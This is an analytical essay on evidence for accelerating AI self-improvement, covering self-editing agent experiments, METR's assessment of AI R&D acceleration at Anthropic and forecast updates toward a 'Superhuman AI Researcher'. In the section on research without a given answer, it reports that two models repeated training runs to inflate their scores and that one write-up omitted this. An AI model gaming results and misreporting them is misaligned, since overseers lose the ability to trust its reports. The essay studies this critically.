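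| 100 | 22 | 4 | 55 | 38 |
| 150 | 38 | 4 | 60 | 41 |

System A appears to accelerate only because it uses more computing power. Its gains rise from 4 points to 8 to 16, but its improver makes more and more calls to the language model, so each block of 50 iterations uses twice as much computing power as the one before. On a fixed budget, A's improver never gets better. System B's improver has become about twice as good, although B's gains have fallen from 30 points to 15 to 5 because it has already solved most of the tasks that its language model can handle.

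In the growth model, a fresh start measures p, how much better the improver works, but not q, how much harder the next gain has become. Showing self-acceleration therefore requires both better results from fresh starts and growing gains in the ordinary run at constant computing power. It also requires comparing at least three copies of the improver, because a single lucky fix can make the last copy better than the first.

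The comparison should include a baseline without self-editing. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task, and a test can recognise a correct answer. With five attempts per task, it solves 83%. If a system used the same computing power to rewrite itself and reached 60%, repeated attempts would have worked better. On real benchmarks, repetition usually helps less because an agent fails some tasks every time. Still, Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which extra revisions and search sometimes helped more than using a larger model.

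Repeated attempts add to the cost of every task, though, while a rewrite is a one-time cost. If a search costs $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did, and four extra attempts cost $4 per task, the search becomes cheaper than the extra attempts after 5,500 tasks.

### Controlled tests of self-editing agents

The imp@k test in *Hyperagents* nearly meets these criteria, but it equalised the number of attempts rather than computing power, and it didn't compare improvers from several stages of the same run. It shows that the improver got better, which is necessary but not sufficient for acceleration. Later self-edits brought little further progress.

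The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver has a similar weakness, because the full run cost about twice as much as the run with the fixed improver. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites work in which the baseline of repeated attempts sometimes performed as well as automatic scaffold changes.

Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues published *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* in September 2026. This survey, which is separate from the one by Chen and colleagues, compares studies by whether they used independent tests, controlled for resources, tried the improver on new tasks and ran for several rounds. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They judge that the studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

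That seems right, although short runs with frozen models are unlikely to reveal acceleration even if it is possible. Chen and colleagues say the most neglected area of the field is measurement good enough to guide governance.

### The loop inside an AI company

Most of the recent claims of acceleration are about a much larger loop, in which people at an AI company use its models to help build the next ones. This loop can change things that a hyperagent can't, including the model's weights, its training data and the hardware. But no single program in the loop reads and rewrites all of itself. When a model writes code for training its successor, people still decide what to train and whether to use the result.

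Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. In his view, each loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal for a particular task, so the loop's quality depends on that signal. Success in one loop doesn't show that the whole system can improve itself. He adds that a model can't yet produce equally good signals for the different layers of its own architecture.

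This is a good objection to calling the company's progress self-improvement by its models. It is less relevant to the speed of that progress, since progress in Solomonoff's equations grows explosively without any machine editing itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about such a loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published on November 5, 2026.

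Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models for the work.

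The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025. If the index had risen by 10 points a year before, METR's estimate would mean that it now rises by 19:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---:|
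| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
| AECI trend | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that trend | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

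METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but says other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. Bot Mutiny also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

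Readers can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

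METR's judgement is more credible because it published unwelcome details, but trust in METR can't replace the missing data. It disclosed, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, and that a METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

Even if the estimate is right, the doubling in the rate of progress may be a one-time increase. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained 14 points a year on its public index after September 2024. Models without this ability gained 6. A new training approach can therefore coincide with much faster progress without the rate continuing to rise. Showing that progress is self-accelerating would require a rate that keeps rising as the models doing the research improve.

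### What a doubling implies about research work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
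2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows as the square root of labour, so the researchers need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace. After several months, sustaining it might take about 10 times as much labour.

The second step depends heavily on the balance between labour and experiments. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up would need only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour.

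Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. These reports are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

The calculation also shows that the feedback could be weak. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace, each further doubling would need another very large gain. The growth models leave open whether better AI models can provide those gains fast enough.

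### Anthropic's own figures

Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude, its language model, writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its software. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

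The share of code that Claude writes is also different from METR's 80%, which is a share of the acceleration. If engineers had spent 40% of their time writing code and now spent none, they would work at most 1.7 times as fast.

In a more useful measurement, Anthropic regularly asks each new model to speed up the same kind of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This resembles the fresh-start test, because later models get larger gains on a recurring task. But people helped to build each model, and code speed is easy to measure, unlike the quality of a research question. The figures are also unaudited, and Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

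By August, Anthropic's estimates of its research speed-up had become harder to interpret. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold, but with less confidence than before because its tests were reaching their limits. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) says METR used the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

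Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI counts as "dramatic acceleration". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under a threshold rule, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

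### Research without a given answer

AI has so far done less well in tests of complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

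By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for time, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both wrote in their records that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. In a self-improving system, an evaluator that accepted such results would keep changes that do nothing.

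Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Implementing a known idea was therefore still difficult. The test covers only one invention, so another might give a different result. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

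*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a similar result. Agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents completed the engineering but, as Salvaggio recounts, failed to abandon approaches that were clearly not working.

These results are consistent with METR's. Researchers can work much faster when agents write code and run experiments, even if the researchers still choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. But the results suggest the company's loop still depends on people for some of its most important steps.

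### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

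METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly the effect AI would have if it accounted for 80% of a doubling of the pace on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

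They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
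| Extending what staff report about their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from a single company. The first method also relies on a model that had just made a poor prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the prediction was poor but reached no strong conclusion. The update is a reasonable response to a surprise, but it adds little independent evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

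### Comparing agents with companies

The experiments and the company data both indicate that better AI can help produce further improvements. Both give the clearest results on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and both are limited by tests that no longer separate good systems from better ones. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

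Capability indexes may also not measure some of the skills that research requires. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

The sizes of the gains can't be compared. Hyperagents gain points on one task over a number of iterations with a frozen model, while AECI tracks many benchmarks over calendar time as Anthropic changes its models, methods and computing power. A hyperagent levelling off doesn't show that Anthropic's progress will level off, because the company can replace the model that limits the agent. Faster progress at Anthropic also doesn't show that a program gains anything from being able to rewrite its own improver.

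The experiments also have controls that a company lacks. Researchers can rerun a hyperagent with its improver frozen, but Anthropic cannot repeat the past year of model development without AI. To measure AI's contribution directly, the company would have to randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without access to its latest models, give the teams equal computing power, and wait months for the results.
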